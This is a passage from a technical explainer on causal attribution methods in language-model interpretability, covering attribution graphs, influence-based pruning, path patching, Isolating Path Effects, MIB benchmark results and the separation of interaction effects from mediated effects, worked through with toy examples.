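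In the acronym graph, the word "National" has very little influence on the output, although the model has to account for the N already in the prompt. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the word acts mainly by changing attention patterns, an effect that a graph with frozen attention leaves out.

### What the route products add up to

Since an arrow's weight already includes the source's activation, multiplying arrows along a route gives the wrong answer. Suppose a source s has activation 2 and a virtual weight of 3 to a feature f, so the arrow from s to f is 6. Another source contributes 4, so f has activation 10. If f's virtual weight to the output Y is ½, the arrow from f to Y is 5. Multiplying the arrows gives 30, but f contributes only 5 to Y in total. The correct product uses the source's activation once and then only virtual weights, which gives 2 × 3 × ½ = 3. The other source's route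 contributes 4 × ½ = 2, and the two routes add up to 5.

For a route s → f → g → Y, the score is

a(s) × w(s→f) × w(f→g) × w(g→Y)

Now add up all the routes from s to the output, whatever their length:

a(s) × [ w(s→Y) + Σ w(s→f) w(f→Y) + Σ w(s→f) w(f→g) w(g→Y) + … ]

Each sum runs over the active features, since nothing passes through an inactive one. By the chain rule, the bracket is the derivative of Y with respect to the source's activation, with every gate, pattern and normalisation factor held fixed. (A gate here is whatever decides if a feature is on or off.) So

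sum of route products from s = a(s) × ∂Y/∂a(s), everything frozen

In the frozen model, Y is a linear function of a(s), so its derivative is constant between the current activation and zero. The sum therefore equals the amount the output would fall if we removed the source by setting its activation to zero and this changed no frozen quantity. If a frozen quantity does change, the frozen model and the real one give the same result only by coincidence.

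In the previous section's terms, the route score is a path-specific effect on a graph where each gate, attention pattern and normalisation factor is a separate node. The chosen edges carry the effect of removing the source through the features and the values that attention heads move. The edges into the gates, patterns and factors are excluded, so these nodes keep their values from the clean run. The route score is therefore a well-defined causal quantity that one could compute by intervening on this graph, but it isn't the effect of removing the source from the model as it normally runs.

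The reference point is zero, as in zero ablation, rather than the source's value on x'. Zero is a natural value for a transcoder feature, which is off most of the time, but less natural for a token, because no token has a vector of zeros. With a counterfactual prompt, a researcher can instead multiply the derivative by the change in the source. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses both versions, with the model's own MLP neurons as nodes in place of transcoder features.

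Removing a source can change gates in two ways. It can push an active feature below its threshold, or it can release a feature that the source was suppressing. Ameisen and colleagues describe a case of suppression in Claude 3.5 Haiku, where features for well-known people and things inhibit a set of "can't answer" features. The model answers a question about Michael Jordan partly because those features are off, but the graph omits this because it shows only active features by default. The single-prompt method was therefore not enough to find the suppressed features, and the researchers compared the prompt with a counterfactual one about the invented name "Michael Batkin".

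### The toy models, linearised

The product example, Y = A + B + 2AB, has a term that multiplies two inputs. An attention head does the same when it multiplies a value by an attention weight. So let B play the part of the attention pattern inside the term 2AB, and freeze it there at its clean value of 1. The frozen model is

Y = A + B + 2A = 3A + B

A's route scores 3 and B's scores 1, which add up to the output of 4. The whole interaction is credited to A. A's score equals its TIE and B's equals its PIE, so the graph contains a noising score for one component and a denoising score for the other. If we froze A in the product term instead, the two scores would swap.

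The gradient times input method freezes nothing and multiplies each input by its ordinary derivative. The derivative is 1 + 2B = 3 for A and 1 + 2A = 3 for B, so the scores add up to 6. Each input gets the full value of the product term, so that term counts twice. *XAI for Transformers* (2022) analysed where the scores from this method stop adding up to the output in transformers. Arora and colleagues show that the doubling occurs in the gated MLPs of most recent models, which multiply two readings of the same stream. They fix it with the half rule, which halves the derivative wherever it passes through such a product. Here A and B then get 2 each, the same as with integrated gradients, which averages the derivative between x' and x.

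Linearising the product example can thus give 3 and 1, 1 and 3, or 2 and 2. All three pairs sum to 4, so we can't use the total to choose between them.

For the saturating example, write P = ReLU(A+B) and Q = ReLU(A+B−1), so that Y = P − Q. On the clean input P is 2, Q is 1, and both gates are open. With the gates frozen open, the model is

Y = (A + B) − (A + B − 1)

The route from A through P scores +1 and the route from A through Q scores −1, so they cancel, as do the two routes from B. The constant −1 inside Q reaches the output with its sign reversed and scores +1, so the whole output is attributed to this bias. But the bias is the same on both inputs, so it cannot distinguish x from x'. It contributes nothing on x' because Q's gate is closed there.

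The table compares how much output each removal costs in the frozen model and in the real one.

| Removed from the clean run | Product example, frozen | Product example, real | Saturating example, frozen | Saturating example, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| A and B | 4 | 4 | 0 | 1 |

In the product example, the frozen model correctly predicts the effect of removing A, because this leaves B, the frozen pattern that multiplies A, unchanged. It is wrong about removing B, because this changes the pattern. It is right about removing both, but only by coincidence, because the value of B doesn't matter once A is gone. In the saturating example, the frozen model is right about removing either component separately, because the other is enough to keep Q's input from going below zero. Removing both closes Q's gate, but the frozen model keeps the gate open and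 still predicts an output of 1.

Noising A or B in the real model also gives 0, so the zeros in the saturating example aren't specific to linearisation. The error on B, however, is specific to freezing, and language models have many components in B's position. Ameisen and colleagues give a simple case: "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt". The model predicts "Sally" because a head attends to the word that followed the earlier "Aunt". The graph shows the earlier "Sally" leading to the predicted "Sally", but not why the head attended there. The same gap appears in their multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended. The graph traced the answer "B" to the letter B in the list of options, but left out how the model identified 1945 as correct.

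The same problem would arise with the IOI circuit. Freezing the name movers' attention patterns would block the S-inhibition heads' influence on them, and the output would be attributed to the copied "Mary" token. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), which applies the method to Qwen-3 models, states that the direct effects are exact but leave out the features' impact on attention patterns.

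Ameisen and colleagues defend freezing attention by arguing that one can first explain the output given where the heads attend, and then explain the attention separately. This is reasonable when attention isn't the interesting part of the computation, and they say they chose their case studies accordingly. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, explained attention patterns through interactions between features and added the result to the graphs. Neuronpedia, a website where people can generate attribution graphs, now offers some for one small Qwen model with separate nodes for attention and a list of the feature pairs that drive it. Pairs are the natural unit of explanation because an attention score depends on a feature at the attending position and another at the position it attends to, and listing them makes explicit the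 interaction that freezing had removed.

### Choosing which routes to draw

Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of arrows, far too many to read. Deciding what to keep requires a score for each node, and Ameisen and colleagues don't use the route products for this. They compute an influence score as follows:

1. Replace every arrow's weight by its absolute value.
2. Divide the arrows into each node by their total, so that each node's inputs sum to 1. Call the resulting table of shares A, with a row for each target and a column for each source.
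3. Add up the products of these shares over all routes of every length: B = A + A² + A³ + …

The power Aⁿ contains the routes with n steps. The formula B = (I − A)⁻¹ − I, where I is the identity matrix, gives the sum of all these powers without listing the routes. A node's influence is its entry in the output's row of B. When the graph covers several candidate tokens, the influence is an average weighted by their probabilities.

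A node's influence is the chance that a random walk backwards from the output passes through it. At each node, the walk chooses among the inputs with probabilities equal to their shares. It ends when it reaches a node with no inputs, which is either a token of the prompt or an error node. On a prompt that the model completes with "telephone", the walk ends at a token 61% of the time with cross-layer transcoders and 37% of the time with per-layer ones.

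For the saturating example, give the bias a node of its own. P's inputs are A and B, with a share of ½ each. Q's inputs are A, B and the bias, all of absolute size 1, with a share of ⅓ each. The arrows into Y are 2 from P and −1 from Q, so their shares are ⅔ and ⅓. A's influence is then

⅔ × ½ + ⅓ × ⅓ = 4/9

B's is the same, and the bias gets ⅓ × ⅓ = 1/9. The route products were 0, 0 and 1, which is nearly the opposite ranking.

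Both sets of numbers are correct. The influence score measures the total size of the effects that pass through a node, ignoring their sign. A and B each have a positive effect on the output and an equal negative one, which is a good reason to keep them when deciding which nodes to examine. A signed score would have dropped both because their effects cancel. But 4/9 does not predict the result of any intervention on this model. Removing A alone leaves the output unchanged, and removing both A and B eliminates it.

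Taking absolute values hides cancellation. If a node receives +100 from one source and −99 from another, its net input is 1, but each source gets a share of about one half. Normalising then discards the scale, so the score can't show that the inputs almost cancelled or that the node hardly matters in absolute terms. The influence scores equal the route products as shares of the output only when every arrow is positive and no bias is left out. The linearised product example meets these conditions, with influence scores of ¾ for A and ¼ for B.

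Normalising does have a practical purpose. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) tried a similar calculation on graphs that link parts of a prompt and a model's answer. Without normalised, non-negative shares, the sums over routes exploded, and influence on a sentence that wasn't the target overwhelmed the rest. The versions without these constraints still did better than scores that ignored indirect routes.

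To prune a graph, the researchers rank the nodes by influence and keep the highest-ranked ones that together account for 80% of the total. They then prune the arrows in a similar way, with a threshold of 98%. This typically leaves about a tenth of the nodes and one arrow in 500. They chose the thresholds by hand and call the choice arbitrary. For another acronym prompt, a threshold of 95% leaves 236 nodes, 80% leaves 55, and 70% leaves 27. The open-source library *circuit-tracer* also uses 80% and 98% by default.

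The 80% is a share of the influence summed over nodes at every depth, which isn't even roughly the same as 80% of the output. Nodes in a chain all pass on the same influence, so a long chain is counted many times. In the saturating example the influences sum to 2, with 1 from the two neurons (⅔ for P and ⅓ for Q) and 1 from A, B and the bias (4/9, 4/9 and 1/9). Ranked by influence, P, A and B make up 78% of the total, and adding Q brings it to 94%. The pseudocode that Ameisen and colleagues publish keeps nodes only while the running total is at or below the threshold, so it would drop Q and the bias. The pruned graph would then show A and B each adding 1 to an output of 1, and would omit Q, the neuron that causes the saturation. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* describes a slightly different rule, which keeps the smallest set that reaches 80% and so would keep Q. One node more or less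 rarely matters in a graph with thousands, but the example shows that pruning can remove a cancelling route and leave the route it cancelled.

After pruning, the remaining arrows also no longer sum exactly to each feature's pre-activation. Mazur and colleagues use the size of this gap to measure how much a pruned graph leaves out. In their image models, pruning increased the average relative error by about 4 percentage points.

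Ameisen and colleagues use influence mainly to rank nodes, and they report that it tracks the effects of removing features better than direct arrows or activations do. Other papers treat it as more than a ranking. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) reports keeping the features that explain 80% "of the effect on the final logit". *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) defines influence as a "(signed) contribution", although the procedure it cites takes absolute values first. *SCAN* (2026), a method for editing a model's knowledge, treats each arrow as a direct causal effect and sums the products over all paths to decide what to prune. A reader of these papers could easily conclude that a node with 44% influence is responsible for 44% of the answer.

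A signed alternative takes little extra computation. Arora and colleagues divide each arrow's value by its target's activation and multiply by the target's own signed score. They call the result the attribution flow, and in a fully linearised graph it equals the sum of the route products that use that arrow. In the saturating example, the flow from A is +1 through P and −1 through Q, whereas the influence calculation gives ⅓ and 1/9.

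## The view that routes must be measured by intervening on them

A frozen model can't predict the effect of a component that changes a frozen quantity, as B does in the product example. Some researchers therefore measure a route's effect in the real model. They change what travels along the route, let the attention patterns and gates on it respond, and record the new output.

### One copy of the input for each route

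Researchers call this technique path patching. Wang and colleagues introduced it in their IOI study to measure how one attention head affects the output through particular later heads. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod et al., 2023) extended it to any set of routes in any computational graph.

Several routes may share a component. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues solve this problem by rewriting the graph as a tree. They copy any component whose output goes to more than one receiver, along with everything upstream of it, so that each receiver has its own copy. They repeat this until the graph contains exactly one copy of the input for each route.

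Take a network with two layers, f₀ and f₁, each with a bypass that adds the layer's input to its output:

h(x) = f₀(x) + x

G(x) = f₁(h(x)) + h(x)

Writing this out in full and numbering each occurrence of x gives

G(x₀, x₁, x₂, x₃) = f₁(f₀(x₃) + x₂) + f₀(x₁) + x₀

Here x₃ feeds the route through both layers, x₂ the route through f₁ only, x₁ the route through f₀ only, and x₀ the route that bypasses both. If all four are equal, the output is the same as the original model's. To patch only the route through both layers, we set x₃ to x' and leave the others at x. The calculation then runs f₀ twice, once on x' for the input to f₁ and once on x for the final sum.

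The patched output is the one in Pearl's definition of a path-specific effect. Because D and E now have separate copies of C, the tree can also isolate the two routes through C that no choice of edges could isolate in the earlier graph.

We still have to choose what the other routes carry. In the product example, the tree has one input for each component:

Y = A(x₁) + B(x₂) + 2A(x₁)B(x₂)

Route A scores 1 if B's route carries x' and 3 if it carries x. These scores are again the PIE and the TIE of A, and both are exact.

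Drawing the graph in more detail shows where the dependence on B arises but doesn't remove it. If we make the product 2AB a separate node, A has two routes. The direct route adds 1 whatever the value of B, while the route through the product adds either 0 or 2, depending on B.

### Testing many routes at once

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues mostly test large sets of routes. Each hypothesis divides all the routes into important and unimportant ones. The important routes keep the clean input, and the others get the counterfactual input. If the hypothesis is right, the output should not change. To score a hypothesis, they average the size of the change over many pairs of inputs and compare it with the change from switching every route to the counterfactual input. This gives the proportion explained, which is 100% when the output never changes.

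They tried this on a small transformer with two layers of attention and no MLPs. Some of its heads perform induction. For example, after a text has mentioned "Nathan", these heads help the model complete a later "N" with "athan". In the standard explanation, a head in the first layer marks each token with the identity of the token before it. A head in the second layer then attends to a position marked with the current token and copies the token at that position.

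For an example prompt, this explanation needs only 15 routes, and it accounted for 28.2% of what two induction heads contributed. Adding routes through other first-layer heads that attend to their own position raised this to 48.6%. Letting the heads match up to three recent tokens instead of one raised it to 55.2%. One head also favours any token that has already appeared, whatever preceded it, and adding the routes for this behaviour brought the total to 73.5%. The two-head explanation was part of the mechanism, but a much smaller part than one might have guessed from attention patterns.

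A high proportion explained doesn't mean the list of routes is complete. In the saturating example, the hypothesis that only A's route matters scores 100%, because switching B to its counterfactual value leaves the output at 1. The hypothesis that only B's route matters also scores 100%. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues give a similar example of a majority vote, where any set containing most of the voters passes the test, and they warn that the test measures sufficiency. In the product example, either route alone gives an output of 1 instead of 4, so it explains 25%.

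Later papers often use "path patching" in a narrower sense. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) defines it as replacing the activations along a single edge. *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a version that measures one head's influence on another while letting everything between them respond, so the score includes indirect influence. Many routes can share an edge. In the earlier example where A also feeds B, two routes reach the output along the edge from B to Y. Patching that edge lowers the output by 3, but it can't show that switching off either route alone lowers the output by 1½.

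### Isolating Path Effects

Isolating Path Effects (IPE), a method that Brunello, Cerutti and colleagues (2025) present in *IPE*, scores complete routes from input to output. It doesn't need to build the tree. It starts from a clean run, in which it saves the input of every component, and follows a change along the route. For a route a → b → c → output, the changes are

Δa = fₐ(x'ₐ) − fₐ(xₐ)

Δb = f_b(x_b + Δa) − f_b(x_b)

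Δc = f_c(x_c + Δb) − f_c(x_c)

where x_b is everything that b reads in the clean run, and Δb is the resulting change in the message it sends. The last step adds Δc to the final residual stream and recomputes the logits. An ablation version begins with Δa = −fₐ(xₐ), which removes the first message instead of replacing it.

The route X → A → B → Y from the earlier example, where B = ½X + ½A and Y = A + B + 2AB, works out as follows:

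1. A's message to B changes from 1 to 0.
2. B receives 0 from A but still receives 1 from X, so its message to Y changes from 1 to ½.
3. Y receives ½ from B but still receives 1 from A, so it falls from 4 to 2½.

The score is 1½, the same as for switching this route off under Pearl's definition. Since everything outside the route keeps its clean value, IPE always measures what switching a route off removes from the clean run.

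Each score is cheap to compute, because only the components on the route have to run again. But the number of routes grows exponentially with depth, and GPT-2 small has trillions of them. Brunello and colleagues therefore search backwards from the output:

1. List every component that feeds the logits directly.
2. Score the unfinished route from each one to the output by changing that component's entire message.
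3. Discard unfinished routes that score below a threshold, and extend the others back by one component.
4. Record a route as complete when it reaches the input.

A forward search could reuse the changes it had already computed. But an unfinished route from the input does not yet reach the output, so scoring it exactly would require running the rest of the model. Brunello and colleagues tried estimating its effect from gradients, but the estimates were poor in the lower layers, where early mistakes harm the search most.

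The backward search assumes that a complete route contributes at most as much as its unfinished part. This can fail when contributions cancel. Suppose C = A − B and Y = C, with A and B both going from 0 on the first input to 1 on the second. C is 0 on both inputs, so the unfinished route from C to Y scores 0 and the search stops there. But the complete routes through A and B score 1 and −1.

The search also misses half of the saturating example, where Y = P − Q. The unfinished route from P scores 2, so the search extends it and finds the routes from A and B through P, which score 1 each. The unfinished route from Q scores −1, which is below any positive threshold, so the search never finds Q, the neuron that causes the saturation. Pruning this model's attribution graph by influence had the same result.

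On the IOI task, IPE recovered 97.5% of the nodes and 47.6% of the edges in the circuit that Wang and colleagues had found by hand. These figures measure only how much of the known circuit IPE found, so a method that returned the whole model would score 100% on both. Brunello and colleagues attribute the lower figure for edges to the number of possible edges, which grows with the square of the number of nodes. The ablation and counterfactual versions of IPE missed different nodes, and together they found every node in the circuit.

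### Scores on the MIB benchmark

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, or MIB, compares methods for finding circuits on the same models, prompts and counterfactuals. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) describe it in *MIB*. A method typically gives each edge of the model a score. The benchmark keeps the highest-scoring edges, up to a share k of the total, and patches counterfactual values into the rest. It then measures the circuit's faithfulness:

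f(k) = (m(circuit) − m(empty circuit)) / (m(full model) − m(empty circuit))

Here m is the logit difference, and the empty circuit has every component patched. A faithfulness of 0 means that the circuit recovers none of the behaviour, and 1 means that it matches the model. Two metrics summarise the curve over all circuit sizes:

- Integrated circuit performance ratio: CPR = ∫₀¹ f(k) dk
- Integrated circuit-model distance: CMD = ∫₀¹ |1 − f(k)| dk

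MIB approximates CPR and CMD using circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them. A method whose circuits matched the model at every size would have a CPR of 1 and a CMD of 0. CPR can exceed 1 because a circuit may favour the right answer more strongly than the model does, for instance by leaving out negative name movers. *Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) points out that CPR rewards this overshoot while CMD penalises it. It also objects that both metrics give circuits with 1–2% of the components the same weight as circuits with 50–51%, although the aim is to find small circuits.

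Brunello and colleagues report these results for the IOI task on GPT-2 small and on Qwen-2.5, a model with half a billion parameters:

| Method | GPT-2 CPR | GPT-2 CMD | Qwen-2.5 CPR | Qwen-2.5 CMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random edge scores | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.28 | 0.72 |
| Exact edge patching | 2.30 | 0.02 | 1.21 | 0.49 |
| Edge patching estimated from gradients (EAP-IG-activations) | 1.82 | 0.03 | 1.63 | 0.01 |
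| IPE, ablation | 0.72 | 0.28 | 0.42 | 0.58 |
| IPE, counterfactual | 2.24 | 0.02 | 0.35 | 0.57 |

On GPT-2, the counterfactual version of IPE is close to exact edge patching. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports that the best CPR there was 2.43, from an entry that combined several edge-scoring methods. On Qwen-2.5, IPE does little better than random scores. Brunello and colleagues suspect that it found too few edges. Qwen-2.5 has more layers and therefore many more routes, and the search kept returning to edges it had already used.

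The CPR of 2.24 and the CMD of 0.02 cannot describe the same circuits, because if faithfulness averages 2.24, its average distance from 1 is at least 1.24. The most likely explanation is that the two evaluations select edges differently, one by signed score and the other by absolute score. IPE's good results on GPT-2 would then come from two families of circuits, one that boosts the right answer and one that reproduces the model's behavior.

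MIB also doesn't evaluate the route scores directly. It requires a score for each edge, so Brunello and colleagues summed the scores of all the routes that use each edge. In the example where A also feeds B, the edge from X to A lies on two routes, which score 3 and 1½ when switched off, for a sum of 4½. Patching the edge lowers Y from 4 to ½, an effect of 3½, and changing the whole input has an effect of only 4. The sum is not the path-specific effect of this edge or of any set of routes. An edge can also rank highly only because the search found many weak routes through it.

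The counterfactual version of IPE adds another distortion because its metric averages the proportional changes in the probabilities of two answers. Even when routes contribute independently to the logits, their separate effects on this scale don't sum to their combined effect, as with the neurons that Vig and colleagues studied. The poor results on Qwen-2.5 could therefore come from the search, the summing or the scale, so they are weak evidence about whether IPE measures individual routes correctly.

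Measuring each edge's effect exactly doesn't guarantee a good circuit. Edge patching does this, yet on Qwen-2.5 it performs worse than an estimate from gradients. Mueller and colleagues suggest this may be partly because the exact method is slow and so was run on fewer examples. They add that patching edges one at a time may not predict what happens when many change together, which is how MIB tests circuits.

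### Skill paths

*Skill Path* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses a three-step method to look for routes that recur across many prompts. It studies three skills in GPT-2 small: using the previous token, induction, and in-context learning (following a pattern set by examples in the prompt).

First, they split each layer into 29 parts whose outputs add up to the layer's output. An MLP is nonlinear, so they run it separately on the incoming stream and on the attention output, and put the difference into a "compensation" component:

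MLP(a + b) = MLP(a) + MLP(b) + compensation

They split the attention output among the heads in the same way.

Second, they prune the resulting graph with ACDC, an algorithm that works backwards from the output, patches each edge, and deletes the edges that have little effect. They do this for prompts that use the skill, for altered prompts that don't, and for the last token or label alone. The altered versions should reveal routes that have nothing to do with the skill.

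The third step is to score each route by the share of samples in which it appears in the circuit for the original prompt but in neither of the other two circuits. Routes that score above a chosen threshold become the skill paths.

This share, which Chen and colleagues call the route's effect, is a frequency. A route that makes a small difference on every prompt can score 1, while one that determines the answer on a third of prompts scores at most ⅓. The score is also not a path-specific effect, because the method computes it without patching the complete route.

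The decomposition is exact because the compensation component contains whatever is left over. In the product example, this split gives A and B 1 each and the compensation 2. In the saturating example, it gives them 1, 1 and −1. *Unveiling Language Skills via Path-Level Circuit Discovery* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the work, always keeps the compensation edges in the graph. The routes can therefore look independent, since pruning never removes the component that contains their interactions.

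With the skill paths removed, the model gave its original answer on at most 8% of prompts, compared with 18–30% when 500 random routes, about as many as a skill has, were removed. This shows that the skill paths matter, but not that they are specific to a skill, because removing any one skill's routes did about as much damage on the prompts for every other skill. In a more informative test in the 2024 version, deleting only the routes that belonged to another skill and not to the one being tested left accuracy at 81% or more.

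Chen and colleagues conclude that complex skills build on simpler ones. By their measure, the overlap between induction and the previous-token skill is 0.74 for skill paths and 0.19 for ordinary ACDC circuits. However, the 2024 and 2026 versions of the paper describe different pruning procedures but report identical removal accuracies and overlaps, so it is unclear which procedure produced them. Both versions test only GPT-2 small.

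### Cost and precision

Critics of intervening on routes usually object that it takes too much computation. *APP* (Andersen, Rudman and colleagues, 2025) reduces this by first discarding attention heads that seem irrelevant to the task. This shrank the search by 56% on average and made path patching 60–93% faster, and the resulting circuits performed similarly. But a path in *APP* is a pair of heads, a sender and a receiver. The number of pairs grows only with the square of the number of heads, so the saving doesn't carry over directly to complete routes. Brunello and colleagues acknowledge that the computation IPE needs grows exponentially as the threshold falls, and that the current version is unsuitable for much larger models.

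Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues avoid listing routes. Their kind of test needs only two inputs for each comparison, however many routes the hypothesis covers, but someone has to propose the hypothesis first. The largest model they tested had 1.5 billion parameters.

The argument for intervening, despite the extra work, is precision. Path patching on a tree gives every route its own input, so it can change one route separately from the others. Chen and colleagues class path patching with methods that can change only a single node or edge, which describes its common use but not the tree version. Interventions can also capture influences on attention that a linearised graph leaves out. In the IOI circuit, researchers can use path patching to send the S-inhibition heads' changed output into only the part of a name mover head that determines where it attends, and then measure how much the answer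 changes.

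## The view that interactions should be reported separately

Path patching measures a route exactly, but in the product example it still gives A's route two scores, 1 and 3. The difference of 2 comes from the term 2AB, which adds to the output only when A and B are both on. Noising includes all of it in A's score, and denoising leaves it out. Vaidyanathan and colleagues argue in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (June 2026, revised in November) that this part of the effect belongs to no single component. They want it measured and reported separately, because a researcher who includes it in one component's score will misjudge what that component does. They took the idea from VanderWeele, who worked out how to separate interaction from mediation.

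### Splitting the total effect in three

The split needs four runs of the model: the two ordinary ones and one patched run in each direction. In the noising run, the change of input reaches the output by every route except those through M. Comparing that run with the counterfactual one gives the pure direct effect:

PDE = Y(x, M(x')) − Y(x')

This is the effect of M's bypass. Subtracting the PIE and the PDE from the total effect leaves

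TE − PIE − PDE = Y(x) − Y(x', M(x)) − Y(x, M(x')) + Y(x')

The right-hand side is the interaction term, INT. We can regroup it as [Y(x) − Y(x, M(x'))] − [Y(x', M(x)) − Y(x')], which is TIE minus PIE, as in the original definition. So

TE = PIE + PDE + INT

TIE = PIE + INT

For component A in the toy models, the numbers are:

| | Product example | Saturating example |
|---|---|---|
| PIE of A | 1 | 1 |
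| PDE (the effect through B) | 1 | 1 |
| INT | +2 | −1 |
| Total effect | 4 | 1 |
| TIE of A | 3 | 0 |

The formula for INT stays the same if M and its bypass swap roles, which is a good reason not to credit INT to either. A and B have the same INT, which in the product example is 2 and comes from the same term for both. Adding the two TIEs counts INT twice and gives 6, while adding the two PIEs leaves it out and gives 2. A two-part split has to attach INT to one side, dividing the total of 4 into 3 and 1 or into 1 and 3. The frozen model gave the same two splits, depending on which factor of the product we froze.

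*Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators* sets out VanderWeele's full four-part decomposition before extending it to a second mediator. The researcher chooses a reference value for the mediator, and the PDE then divides into the effect that the bypass would have at that value and a "reference interaction" with the value M(x'). If the reference value is M(x') itself, the reference interaction is zero, leaving three parts. Patching from a counterfactual prompt amounts to this choice, but zero ablation doesn't. Suppose Y = A + B + 2AB as before, but A goes from 1 to 2 while B goes from 0 to 1. The total effect is 6, with a PIE of 1, a PDE of 3 and an INT of 2. With A at zero, however, B would add only 1, so 2 of the 3 units of "direct" effect depend on A starting at 1.

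Ikram and VanderWeele (2015), in *A proposed clinical and biological interpretation of mediated interaction*, complain that researchers usually treat INT as a nuisance, and they offer cases where it accounts for the whole effect. Clownfish, for example, are all born male. In each group one adult male turns female, and she lays eggs that a male fertilises. If the group of males is the cause, the female is the mediator and offspring are the outcome, then neither males alone nor a female alone can produce the outcome. The PDE and the PIE are therefore both zero, and the whole effect is interaction. An analyst who reports the TIE would attribute all the offspring to the female, while one who reports the PIE would attribute none to her.

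Their medical examples differ in whether the damage heals. Acid reflux inflames the oesophagus, which can lead to cancer, but in their simplified account the inflammation subsides when the reflux stops. The inflammation causes cancer only while the reflux continues, so the effect is interaction. Heavy radiation damages the gonads permanently, and infertility follows even if the exposure has ended, so that effect is a PIE. A doctor would want to know which kind of case this was, but couldn't tell from the TIE alone.

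### Reading the sign

When a component has a positive PIE, a positive INT means that clean values in the rest of the model amplify the component's contribution, and a negative INT means that they make the component partly redundant. If INT exactly cancels the PIE, as in the saturating example, the component is completely redundant. If INT is even more negative, the component's effect changes sign. For example, with Y = A + B − 2AB, switching A on adds 1 when B is off and subtracts 1 when B is on, so the PIE is 1, the TIE is −1 and INT is −2.

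Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, reach a similar classification by sorting the connections in a circuit into three kinds of gate. They prove the pattern that Heimersheim and Nanda described for AND and OR gates, and they add an "ADDER" gate, whose inputs simply add and which both directions of patching find in full. Their method runs both searches and compares the results. For gates with two inputs that both go from 0 to 1, the scores of either input are:

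| Gate | PIE | TIE | INT | Found by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 0 | 1 | +1 | noising only |
| OR | 1 | 0 | −1 | denoising only |
| ADDER | 1 | 1 | 0 | both |

INT gives a finer measure because it doesn't depend on a threshold. In the product example, A has a PIE of 1 and a TIE of 3. With a threshold of ½, both searches find A and the method classes the gate as an ADDER, though half the total effect is interaction. With a threshold of 2, only noising finds A and the method classes the gate as an AND. A related problem arises when the two searches don't work at the same granularity, because some ADDER connections then end up among the ANDs or ORs. Chen and colleagues devised a misalignment score to check for this.

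The sign of INT is harder to interpret when a component does harm. Suppose the component's PIE is −2 and its TIE is −1. INT is then +1, even though the rest of the model dampens the component's effect rather than amplifying it. Vaidyanathan and colleagues therefore interpret INT together with the PIE, and they note that different relationships between components can produce the same sign.

INT also depends on the scale of the output. The two components from earlier that each added 2 to a logit difference of −4 have an INT of zero in logits but 28 percentage points in probability. The product example loses its interaction if we take the square root of the output, because the four runs then give 0, 1, 1 and 2. The saturating example, whose runs give 0, 1, 1 and 1, keeps its interaction under any rescaling that keeps 1 above 0, because A is still redundant once B is on. So a difference in size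 between PIE and TIE may come from the metric, but if a component has an effect in one direction of patching and none in the other, no such rescaling will remove the interaction.

### Interaction as curvature

The size of an interaction depends on how the later layers respond to the sum of a component's output and its bypass.

Let δM be the change in M's output between x' and x, and δB the change in what the bypass adds to the stream at the same place. Let z' be the stream there on x', and let Ψ be the function that the rest of the model computes from the stream to the output measure. The four runs evaluate Ψ at the corners of a parallelogram:

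- Y(x') = Ψ(z')
- Y(x', M(x)) = Ψ(z' + δM)
- Y(x, M(x')) = Ψ(z' + δB)
- Y(x) = Ψ(z' + δM + δB)

The PIE is the change in output along one side of the parallelogram, and the TIE is the change along the opposite side. They can differ only if the slope in M's direction changes as the bypass moves. Second derivatives measure changes in slope, and the Hessian is the matrix that contains all of them. Integrating along both directions gives the result that Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove:

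INT = δMᵀ H̄ δB

where H̄ is the Hessian of Ψ averaged over the parallelogram. It follows that

|INT| ≤ ‖δM‖ × ‖δB‖ × (the largest curvature on the parallelogram)

The interaction thus depends on how far the component moves, how far its bypass moves, and how sharply the downstream function Ψ bends. It is zero if either the component or the bypass doesn't move. It is also zero if Ψ is additive in the two, meaning that the effect of moving one is the same wherever the other is. Linear functions are additive, and so are some curved ones, such as A² + B².

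In the product example, the second derivative of Y with respect to A and B is 2 everywhere and both components move by 1, so the formula gives 2 × 1 × 1 = 2. The saturating example has sharp corners where second derivatives don't exist, so the formula doesn't apply directly. The usual parts of modern transformers (softmax, the normalisation layers, and the activation functions GELU and SiLU) do have the derivatives that the proof requires. The definition of INT and the two conditions under which it vanishes don't need derivatives.

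Vaidyanathan and colleagues also give an approximation that uses only the Hessian at z'. It is reliable only when the curvature is roughly constant over the parallelogram. It fails in a smoothed version of the saturating example, where 0.1 × ln(1 + e^(10t)) replaces ReLU(t). INT is then about −0.8, but the Hessian at x' gives +2.5. The sign is wrong because x' sits where the output begins to rise, while the bend that makes A and B redundant lies halfway across the parallelogram.

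They make a similar mistake about Tracr, a tool that compiles programs into transformers whose workings are known in advance. They argue that Tracr models have no interactions because the models are piecewise affine, meaning made of linear pieces joined together. But the saturating example is also piecewise affine, and its INT is −1. The interaction has to be zero only if all four corners fall on the same piece. Tracr models may well have small interactions in practice, but being piecewise affine doesn't guarantee it.

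INT depends heavily on the choice of x'. If a more similar prompt makes both δM and δB ten times smaller, INT shrinks by a factor of about 100 while the PIE shrinks by only about ten. In the product example, raising A and B from 0 to 0.1 gives a PIE of 0.1 and an INT of 0.02, so the interaction falls from twice the PIE to a fifth of it. Vaidyanathan and colleagues think this explains why Vig and colleagues found nearly additive effects in their study of gender bias, where the two prompts differed by a single word. Near-additivity on such a pair is weak evidence about prompts that are further apart.

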